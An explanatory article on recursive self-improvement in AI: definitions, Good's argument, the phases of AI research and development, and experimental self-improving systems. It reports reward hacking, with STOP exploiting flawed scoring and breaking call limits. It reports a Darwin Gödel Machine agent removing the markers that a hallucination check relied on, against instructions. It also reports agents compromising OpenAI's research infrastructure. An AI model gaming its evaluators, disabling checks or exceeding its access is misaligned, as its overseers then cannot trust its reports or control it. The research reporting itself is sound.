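# Recursive self-improvement in AI systems and what counts as a capability concern

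## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system produces a more capable successor that is in turn better at producing successors. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, imagined people putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. He thought an "explosion" would follow, and that it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. For decades the idea interested mainly futurists, novelists and a few philosophers and computer scientists, but AI companies now publish progress reports on it. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company has not reached recursive self-improvement and that it is not inevitable, but that it could come before most institutions are ready.

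People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, and some of the disagreement over whether it is "already happening" is about the definition. Telling the meanings apart requires a little knowledge of how AI models are made.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. It consists of a file of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model behaves. To set these numbers, developers gather a huge body of text, code and other data. A training program then gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. All of this takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models and to do experiments. According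 to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025.

In post-training, which follows this first phase, developers refine the model for particular kinds of work. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the same survey, reports that improvements increasingly come from this stage. One post-training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, matters for the argument over self-improvement. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code that must pass tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,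 credits this method with several of the recent gains in coding and mathematics.

Developers then test what the model can do and what might go wrong with it. Favaro and Clark divide the human work in this process into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). The term "AI research and development" covers both.

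A trained model on its own only turns an input into an output, usually text. To let it act, developers put a scaffold around it, an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next one. A model that acts this way over many steps towards a goal is an agent. An agent can improve several things, including its scaffold and the methods used to train models. Writing a better scaffold can make it more useful in an afternoon, without any change to the model's weights, but a better training method improves nothing until a person or an AI system pays for a training run that uses it.

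### Good's argument

Good gave the argument its best-known form six years after his first attempt. An ultraintelligent machine, as Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined it, is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. His own statement takes three sentences. With the missing steps filled in, mostly as the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled them in, it runs like this:

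1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine. So that machine can design one better than itself.
5. The same holds for the machine it designs, and for each one after that.
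6. So, if the machines do what they are able to do, there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often drop that proviso. Good also wanted such a machine to be built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument concerns what would happen if such a machine were built, so it doesn't depend on when.

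The argument's weak point is step 5. Even if the first machine can outdo its human designers, it doesn't follow that the second can outdo the first by a worthwhile margin, or the third the second. Chalmers calls the assumption needed here the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks opponents do best to attack this assumption, and he shows how it could fail. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the series never ends and each machine is better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the one the series began with. J. Storrs Hall similarly argues that if humans can eventually build their equal, that equal can do so too, but it doesn't logically follow that either can produce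 improvement without limit.

Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't depend on general intelligence, which many people doubt is a single thing. It requires only a capacity that a system can use to build another system with more of it, such as programming skill. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they correlate with that capacity. This version fits the present debate better than Good's because AI companies are trying to automate AI research and development, and we can ask whether they are succeeding without first defining intelligence.

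### Seed AI, and getting better at getting better

Good did not specify how the machines would do this. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) gave the name "seed AI" to an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He distinguishes the improver from the material it improves. Human culture has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains doing the work have stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky calls this a weakly self-improving process. He found no natural example of a strongly self-improving process, in which the gains make the improver itself more intelligent.

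Yudkowsky's paper is more cautious than the idea's reputation might suggest. He argues that a seed AI doesn't avoid the difficulty of building an intelligent system, because self-improvement helps only once the system has some intelligence to apply. Early on, the human programmers would contribute nearly everything. The system would work on small parts of itself, using clear performance measures that the programmers supplied. Much of what coding agents do at AI companies today fits this description.

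The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, drew the boundaries more finely, with three levels:

- **Self-modification** changes a program's code without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves so that security software will fail to recognise them, and do exactly what they did before.
- **Self-improvement** makes a program perform better while its basic algorithm stays put. A genetic algorithm, for instance, breeds and selects better settings against a fixed measure of success. Returns shrink quickly. Yampolskiy's illustration is a program that optimises other programs for speed and is turned on its own code: it might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and soon nothing.
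- **Recursive self-improvement** replaces the algorithm itself with a fundamentally better one, and does so more than once, each version being better than the last at producing the next. The system has to get "better at getting better".

Yampolskiy adds a test that is still useful, which is whether a change makes a system better at improving itself. Buying more memory doesn't count, even though the system will run better. Engineering a faster kind of memory might count. When Yampolskiy wrote, he knew of no working software at the third level. Programs that rewrite parts of themselves have since become common in research, though which level they reach is disputed.

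### Three things people now mean

Two researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found the term used so inconsistently that they decided not to use it in any technical sense. They write that everyone agrees it refers to feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. Some people apply it to any such feedback, while others require the feedback to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Still others reserve the term for fully autonomous growth.

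Suppose a company takes twelve months to produce each new model, and each is better than the last by the same proportion. Then one model helps with the coding, and its successor takes only nine months. This is recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense, because a model has helped build its successor. If later models help no more than that one did, each will also take nine months, and the company has had a single, permanent speed-up. But if the gaps shrink to seven months and then five because each model is a better researcher than the one before, the loop reinforces itself, even though people may still be choosing every experiment. The loop is closed when AI does every step, including choosing what to try. A closed loop could still be slow, with each successor taking longer to find than the last. Evidence of acceleration is therefore only indirect evidence of autonomy, and vice versa.

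Public statements often confuse the different meanings of "recursive self-improvement." In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collected some sixty years of definitions, including differing ones from Jack Clark. *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Clark's newsletter of the same month allows both this "maximalist" version and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* describes a team building systems that will "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research, which covers nearly the whole range of meanings. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun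 notes that engineers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which counts as recursive self-improvement on the loosest definition. In the same article, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls the pursuit of self-improving AI probably the worst idea in human history, but he is referring to the autonomous kind.

Favaro and Clark describe a scale of automation based on Anthropic's own history. At first, people wrote all the code and documents themselves. From 2023, chatbots produced short snippets for engineers to copy into a text editor. From 2025, coding agents could write and edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. The last stage, which they date "20XX?", is "closing the loop", when agents could build and train models on their own. OpenAI has described two points on a similar scale. Fortune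 (2026) reported in September that the company believed it had reached an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming to have, by March 2028, an automated researcher that could set its own questions.

The debate also uses a simpler division, into weak and strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron, or railways carried the rails for more railways. It is strong when the technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which no technology is known to have done. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy use the same terms for a different distinction, whether the improver itself improves. Asking who set the tasks helps to tell weak recursion from strong, and to avoid the common mistake of concluding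 that AI has taken over AI research because it speeds that research up.

The comparison with iron is limited, however, because smiths never delegated decisions to iron. Favaro and Clark report that engineers at Anthropic still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that the large remaining gap is in judgement about which goals to choose. This looks like a gradual shift, and weak recursion could become strong without anyone being able to say exactly when.

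### Whose self?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The question is fair because when one model helps train another, the first model's weights don't change and only the second model improves. Yampolskiy noticed in 2015 that if each generation replaces most of the code, the code can't be the self that improves. He therefore described such a system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

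One could also count the whole company, including both staff and models, as the system that improves. Yampolskiy calls the progress of such mixed teams "indirect" recursive improvement, but he doubts that it counts as self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves stay the same.

The choice of boundary affects safety. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, an essay from an online forum, separates "hard" self-improvement, where an AI modifies itself, from the "easy" kind, where it builds a successor. It argues that only the easy kind risks misalignment, meaning a system whose goals differ from the intended ones, because only the easy kind creates a new system. That conclusion seems hasty, since a system that rewrites its own weights might also end up with different goals, and calling it the same system would not make it safer. But the essay is right that the goals of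 each new successor are uncertain, both to the older model and to the people in charge.

Salvaggio uses the question to argue for scepticism. Any improvement loop needs a signal that shows whether a change helped, and wherever people leave the loop, that signal has to replace their judgement. Tests can provide it for code, but nobody has an equally clear signal for choosing a research direction. He also doubts that many identically trained copies of one model will bring the variety that discovery needs, though he allows that it is possible. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. This is a serious objection to expecting a closed loop from present methods, but it doesn't rule one out.

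### What a capability concern is

A capability concern is an ability of an AI system that changes what precautions people need to take, whether or not anyone has misused it yet. Skill at finding security flaws in software is a clear example. Favaro and Clark report that one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a defensive project. An attacker could use the same skill, so the developer has to think about who gets access before any attack happens. Capability concerns are therefore a matter for evaluations done in advance. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the think tank IISD, recommends such evaluations to look for potentially dangerous behaviour, along with incident reports to gather evidence afterwards.

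Whether self-improvement is a capability concern depends on the kind of self-improvement. A model that suggests snippets of code to an engineer changes very little. A reinforcing loop shortens the time between models, which leaves less time for testing and building safeguards. A closed loop removes the people who might notice a fault passing from a model to its successor. Favaro and Clark fear that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound this way until people lose control, and they conclude that securing, monitoring and shaping such systems would matter much more. Several developers have tried to set capability thresholds in advance, meaning the levels of ability at which their safeguards must change.

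People can want an ability and still call it a capability concern. In statements quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, OpenAI values the automated researcher partly because it could also do safety research, but says that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

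## What would an AI system need in order to build a better successor?

To build a successor without human help, an AI system would have to do everything that an AI company's staff now do between one model and the next. That work is hard to list. Economists who study automation usually use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, but its entry for computer scientists is so general that it could describe almost any work with software. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a more detailed list for AI research and development alone, with more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. They drew it up from published work and brainstorming, and they call it a first attempt. They also acknowledge that future systems might make progress in ways that look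 nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

Ajeya Cotra uses the term "adequacy", one of the definitions Cunningham collected, for the first point at which machines can just barely keep a field producing anything without people. To close the loop, an AI system would have to be adequate at all six phases, but it wouldn't have to excel at any of them. A system that is excellent at five phases but inadequate at the sixth will stop once people no longer handle the sixth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use agents, also warns that a failure at any step can constrain the entire loop.

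### The six phases

Deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put people and compute takes research judgement. Poor decisions are hard to notice because the work that follows can go perfectly. A company can spend a month on an experiment that runs as planned but makes no difference to the next model. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank RAND, reports that no AI system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda. Better testing would solve only part of the problem because, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, someone or something must first choose which ideas are worth testing.

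In the design phase, the designer turns a direction into a specific idea and an engineering plan. This requires knowing what others have tried, thinking of a change that might work, and setting up a comparison that could show if it doesn't. A poor comparison does more harm than a poor idea, which wastes only one experiment. If the new method gets more compute than the old one, it will probably look better whether or not it is, and the rest of the cycle will build on a false conclusion.

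Building includes writing code and assembling datasets. A bug that doesn't crash the program can do more harm than one that does, because it is harder to notice. For example, a bug that lets test questions into the training data raises the model's scores without improving its ability. Some of this work isn't programming. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised, which AI may be unable to do for some time.

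Epoch AI divides the run phase into monitoring training and evaluation runs and fixing the ones that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping released models available to users. This work takes patience and quick diagnosis, since every hour of delay wastes expensive compute, and an undetected fault can ruin a whole run and delay the successor by weeks. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Its model Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, which took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

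The analyst has to tell a real effect from luck and distrust a pleasing result. A mistake can carry over into later cycles, because the company builds the false finding into the successor and plans further work around it. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that, without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. An expert named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI is still not good enough at evaluating its own results.

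AI agents doing research would need some way to communicate their findings, or each would repeat the others' dead ends. Epoch AI's researchers suggest that AI systems might not need to write memos if they have other ways of sharing what they know. Chen and colleagues mention "scientific amnesia", in which a system's results improve from one research campaign to the next but it builds up no knowledge of method. As long as people supervise the work, they also depend on written reports to find out what the agents did.

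### What skill alone does not supply

Even a system that could do all of this would need compute, access to the weights and the training infrastructure, a measure of improvement that it could not game, and a way to pass its gains on to the successor.

The first requirement is compute, because testing ideas about training takes much more of it than coming up with them. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. How tightly compute limits the process is a question for later, but someone has to pay for it and allocate it.

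An AI system would need people to let it change training code and start training runs. A model available only through a chat window may give excellent advice on training methods, but it can't do either. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues write that agents inside AI companies have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence future systems. People can also take access away. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. The compute going into reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

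The measure of improvement is probably the hardest of the four to provide. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, which determines whether one version is better than another and might be a proof checker, a set of software tests, another model or a person. They rank evaluators from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator is strongest. Nobody has a formal verifier for "better at AI research". With a weaker measure, a system can raise its score by exploiting flaws in the test, even without intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards the score rewards whatever raises it.

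A sufficiently capable successor may outgrow a measure of improvement that was fixed in advance, but letting the system revise the measure creates a different danger. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain suggests that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", and notes how different the descendants could be after a few generations. Chen and colleagues divide the whole subject on this basis. "Bounded self-refinement" improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study the bounded kind.

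Finally, an improvement has to end up in something the successor inherits, such as the training code, the data or the scaffold. When a model revises a draft answer, the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. Some systems adjust their weights during use, but those changes may last only a session. Changes to a scaffold can accumulate for as long as someone keeps the scaffold, and changes made in training persist in the weights. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the process, includes both a loss and a delay. Only part of a potential gain may survive the development pipeline, and that part improves research only after a delay. If each model takes a year to build, improvements that have to pass through training can feed back into research at most once a year.

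### Why the ability to improve must itself improve

A chess program can meet several of these conditions without being an example of recursive self-improvement. If it plays millions of games against itself, it gets stronger, keeps what it has learned, and has an excellent measure of progress in its wins and losses. But it doesn't get any better at designing chess programs, and the procedure it uses to learn from its games, which people wrote, stays the same throughout.

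A faster chip comes closer, because it speeds up every experiment that runs on it, but by itself it gives only one boost. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which is close to Yampolskiy's, is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A better coding model may well pass that test, since coding is part of AI research, but only while coding is one of the things slowing the research down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly cautions that a change to one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general research ability.

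*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which concerns robots, separates three questions: whether the system acts better, whether its new teaching procedure works better, and whether the improved improver can improve itself. It proposes answering the third by revising the improver twice on equal budgets, once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge frozen. If the two revisions are equally good, the system has repeated the same process without getting better at improving itself.

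*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compares an ordinary improver with one that had itself been through a round of improvement. The ordinary improver added 4.9 points on average to a system's score, while the improved one added 7.2 points to the same system on the same budget. Returns still diminished over further rounds. By the fifth, the improved improver's gains had shrunk to 1.4 points and the ordinary improver's to 0.7.

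### One change, from idea to successor

A hypothetical example shows how the requirements fit together. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries each checkable problem eight times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the others. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, training has no better attempts to favour, and the compute is wasted. This happens in about 92 per cent of cases when the model has a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem on each attempt, but in fewer than 1 per cent when the chance is 50 per cent. An agent therefore proposes predicting which problems will waste compute in this way and skipping them.

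1. **Proposal.** The agent has noticed the waste in the logs of earlier runs. Its suggestion is one of several dozen, and *a person decides* which of them deserve compute.
2. **Test design.** The agent plans to train two copies of a small model, one with skipping and one without, on the same budget. *A person decides* which scores will count as success and how large a gain would be worth having.
3. **First runs.** The agent writes the code, starts the runs and repairs them when they fail. People may have nothing to decide here unless the agent wants more compute than they allotted. The new method reaches the old score with 50 units of compute instead of 100.
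4. **Interpretation.** On a closer look, the small model has become worse at the hardest problems. It failed all of them early on, so the program skipped them and it never learned them. The agent suggests bringing skipped problems back from time to time. *A person decides* whether to trust the repaired result.
5. **Scaling up.** On a much larger model, the method needs 80 units where the old one needed 100. Larger trials are expensive, so *a person decides* whether to run one at all and whether the smaller saving is still worth pursuing.
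6. **Adoption.** The company combines the change with others for its main training run. Some of them remove the same waste, and the saving falls to 10 units in 100. *A person decides* what goes into the run, when to start it and whether to stop it.
7. **Succession.** The company tests the finished model for both ability and safety. *A person decides* whether to release it, and whether to give it the job of the agent that made the proposal.

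AI companies don't publish their approval procedures in this detail, so the exact points where people step in are guesswork. The kinds of decision are the ones OpenAI says its people still make: setting priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and choosing whether to scale, pause or deploy. The shrinking gain also has a real counterpart. Anthropic set agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, after people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

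The example is recursive if the new model does the agent's job better than the agent did, but not if the company has merely saved a tenth of its compute. Even if the new model is better, people may describe what happened differently. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in AI-assisted research, while others see ordinary tools in a workflow that humans drive. Which description fits the example depends on who is really making the decisions. Counting the decisions made by humans won't settle this, because a person who approves whatever the agent recommends is formally in charge of all of them.

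### A scale with five levels

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, posted by Duan and colleagues on 10 September 2026, grades AI systems by how much of their own improvement they direct. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the scale has five levels, and people lead development at the lower ones. At higher levels, systems are increasingly able to identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and at the top they improve their own process of improvement. In the example, an agent that only wrote the code for skipping problems would rank near the bottom, while one that found the waste unprompted and chose the remedy would rank higher. To reach the top level, an agent would have to do something like redesign the company's whole procedure for finding and testing such ideas, and do it well.

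The scale measures a system's autonomy, not its power, so a modest system can reach the middle of the scale. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper about reusable skills for robots, places its method at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. Its improvement loop keeps the model frozen and improves only things outside it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats autonomy and the strength of the evidence as different aspects of improvement, so a paper could describe a very autonomous system but give little evidence that it improved.

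Epoch AI has a separate scale, which is easy to confuse with the other because both end at 5. It rates single tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works end to end with little or no human involvement. Anthropic has applied it to its own research, and Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that it found no measured area in which Claude was fully autonomous as of August 2026. AI could score 4 on most tasks at a company, completing them from a high-level request, while people still chose every direction.

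Duan and colleagues acknowledge that moving up their scale could take enormous amounts of compute, as well as human supervision to check that the gains are real, and that the effort is pointless if the resources used outweigh the gains. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

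### Must it improve its hardware too?

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks the idea that AI will start generating better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He told Live Science that programs have refined themselves in response to feedback for decades, but that doing the research needed for a more powerful successor is far harder. He says a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the resulting system "exhaustively in real world settings".

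The demand about training is part of what recursive self-improvement means for today's models, but the one about hardware seems too strong. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic describes "compute multipliers", improvements that let a company train the same model with less computing. With a multiplier of 4, 100 units of computing can train a model that would once have needed 400. Anthropic adds that multipliers stack. If they stack perfectly, two changes worth 1.25 each come to about 1.56. Anthropic is describing its own competitive advantage, and the example above shows how overlapping changes can yield less than that. Still, better software can partly substitute for better hardware, and a system that finds such software improves its successor on the machines it already has.

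Hardware may still limit how far the process goes. Anthropic lists chip production and electricity among the factors that might stall progress. But the system doesn't have to supply these itself. People already make better chips every few years, and using them would not make an AI less able to design its successor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that self-improvement can be autonomous without being completely independent of human infrastructure, provided that one specifies where humans are involved.

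Bentley's argument about testing is stronger. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. A loop that relied on benchmarks alone could therefore produce successors whose scores keep rising while their useful work improves much less.

How much outside testing the loop needs depends on what it is meant to improve. For a training method, the real-world test is a full-scale training run, which takes place in a data centre and requires no robots, hospitals or members of the public. The exhaustive testing Bentley demands is also more than AI companies do for the models they release today. A system could probably get better at AI research with much less testing than that, but nobody would then know how its successors behave outside AI research.

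## Which AI systems have already improved themselves, and what did they change?

Researchers have built several systems that rewrite part of themselves and score better afterwards. Most of these systems rewrite their scaffolds and leave the underlying model unchanged, though a few search for better ways to train a model. Most experiments measure only how well the final version does its task, so it is harder to tell whether any of these systems became better at making improvements.

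Chen and colleagues sort such systems by what improves and by who checks the improvement. They count four things that can improve:

- **Behaviour in use** (393 papers). A model revises its answers or adjusts its weights for one session, or an agent rewrites its scaffold.
- **Weights, through training** (340 papers). A model generates the data or rewards for its own further training.
- **The evaluator** (318 papers). The system improves its own tests or judges.
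- **The research process** (139 papers). The system does AI research, which covers everything from agents that write papers to programs that search for better algorithms.

The other axis is how much people review the changes. A person may review every change, or an automatic score may judge the changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Chen and colleagues call the loop closed if nobody reviews anything. A closed loop doesn't require AI to do every step, since a person may still have chosen the goal and written the test. They found few closed loops of any kind, and they consider a closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator the most consequential combination. They also point out that outsiders know only what companies publish about their internal work, so the researchers may have missed the most advanced systems.

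Most of the systems below ran for days or weeks without anyone approving individual changes, so on the second axis they are closed if one looks only at the run. If one looks at the whole project, they have people auditing them, because people wrote the tests beforehand and decided afterwards what to do with the results.

### From proof to testing

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, would not need anyone to check its changes. While it works on its problems, part of the program searches for a proof that a specific rewrite of its code would produce a higher expected score than leaving the code unchanged. It makes the rewrite only if it finds such a proof. It can rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, so it doesn't fit neatly into any one of the four categories.

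Requiring proof that a change will help rules out changes that only look like improvements. But in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. For example, an agent that gives itself a tool for running software tests may not improve, because the effect depends on how its model was trained and on the tasks it meets. A tool designed for one setting may hinder the agent in another. Nobody knows how to derive a model's response to a new tool from its weights, and it is much easier to add the tool and see what happens.

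According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Schmidhuber's idea was not feasible until agents based on language models arrived, and later systems replaced the proof with tests. Tests are much easier to carry out than proofs, but they show only that a change raised the score on the tasks tried.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), is an early system that improved its own code. It is now mainly of historical interest because its models are long outdated. STOP starts with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a scoring function, prompts a language model for better versions of the program, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code if it has a way to score improvers. STOP scores an improver by the average score of the programs it produces on a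 set of practice tasks. In each round, the current improver works on its own code, and the version it returns becomes the improver for the next round.

STOP's average results on fresh problems rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improved version of the improver also did better than the original on five tasks that had not been used to improve it. Its solutions raised the score from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on 3-SAT, a logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on an assignment problem. Although this version was better at improving other programs, Zelikman and colleagues caution that it need not be better at improving itself. They don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

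STOP also exploited flaws in its scoring. In one version of the experiment, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't enforce the limits on how often a program could call the model, programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the improver selected them.

### A coding agent that edits its own scaffold

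The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a whole coding agent and keeps many versions instead of one. Zhang and colleagues began with a simple agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
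2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The rule for picking parents gives weak agents a small chance. Among agents without offspring, one that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth. An agent's chance halves after its first working offspring. Two versions in the final agent's lineage scored worse than their parents.

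The agent could change its prompts, tools and working procedure. The models' weights, the rule for choosing which agents to build on and the coding benchmarks used for scoring stayed fixed. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering improvements. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file, for instance, and a later version added a way to replace a single passage. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

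Zhang and colleagues also tested whether later agents were better at making improvements. In a control run, the original agent did all the editing, rather than its improved descendants. Gains tapered off early, and the final score on SWE-bench was 39 per cent, against 50 for the full system. On a 50-task sample of Polyglot, the control run scored 28 per cent and the full system 38. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the ten-point gap.

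This is good evidence that the later agents were better at changing agents, but the skill was narrow. They got better at carrying out ideas that came from o1, which stayed the same throughout. The archive, which people designed and the agents could not alter, mattered more than the self-improvement. Without it, each version edited the latest one, and the score on SWE-bench reached only 23 per cent.

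The evidence that the gains carry over to other models is less clear than Zhang and colleagues suggest. When they put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent in the original scaffold. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot with another model, o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. They count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a gain of about one point seems weak evidence for that.

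In a separate experiment, the system tried to stop its agents from inventing results. The underlying model sometimes wrote out the output of tests that it had never run. The agent's code put special markers around real tool results, and a hidden check looked for those markers in the model's own text as a sign that it was imitating a result. After two rounds of changes, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against instructions. This left the check with nothing to detect, although the model could still invent results. Zhang and colleagues saw agents evade the check more often when they could read its code.

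Later systems select more directly for the ability to improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as using a measure called metaproductivity, which accounts for how well an agent's descendants do. An agent with a mediocre score may be worth keeping if it produces good successors. Another system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure that proposes changes. That procedure was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

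### Speeding up the training of the next model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs other than itself, some of which Google uses to build AI. In Chen and colleagues' scheme it belongs with research, and people check its results. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts when a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator. The system then gives Google's Gemini models an earlier program from its database, along with some other past attempts, and prompts them for an edit. It applies the edit, runs the evaluator, and stores the new program with its score for later rounds.

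AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing resources in Google's data centres. It also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster on average, and achieved a 32 per cent speedup in a piece of code that runs a finished model. It simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, though another design tool independently found the same simplification.

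AlphaEvolve made a multiplication program used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster. This shortened the training by 1 per cent, which implies that the program accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. The gain would be hard to fake because AlphaEvolve could change how the program divided up the multiplication but not the multiplication itself, so it couldn't gain speed by returning wrong answers. The program also had to work on input sizes not used in the search.

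Gemini helped to speed up its own training, but AlphaEvolve did not become better at finding improvements. Its search procedure stayed fixed, except that it could evolve some of the wording in its prompts. A shorter training run gives only a one-time boost. The improvements would compound if the savings were used to train a better Gemini, since Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models. They also suggest training the next Gemini on AlphaEvolve's discoveries, but had not done so. They describe the gains as moderate and report that each cycle took months.

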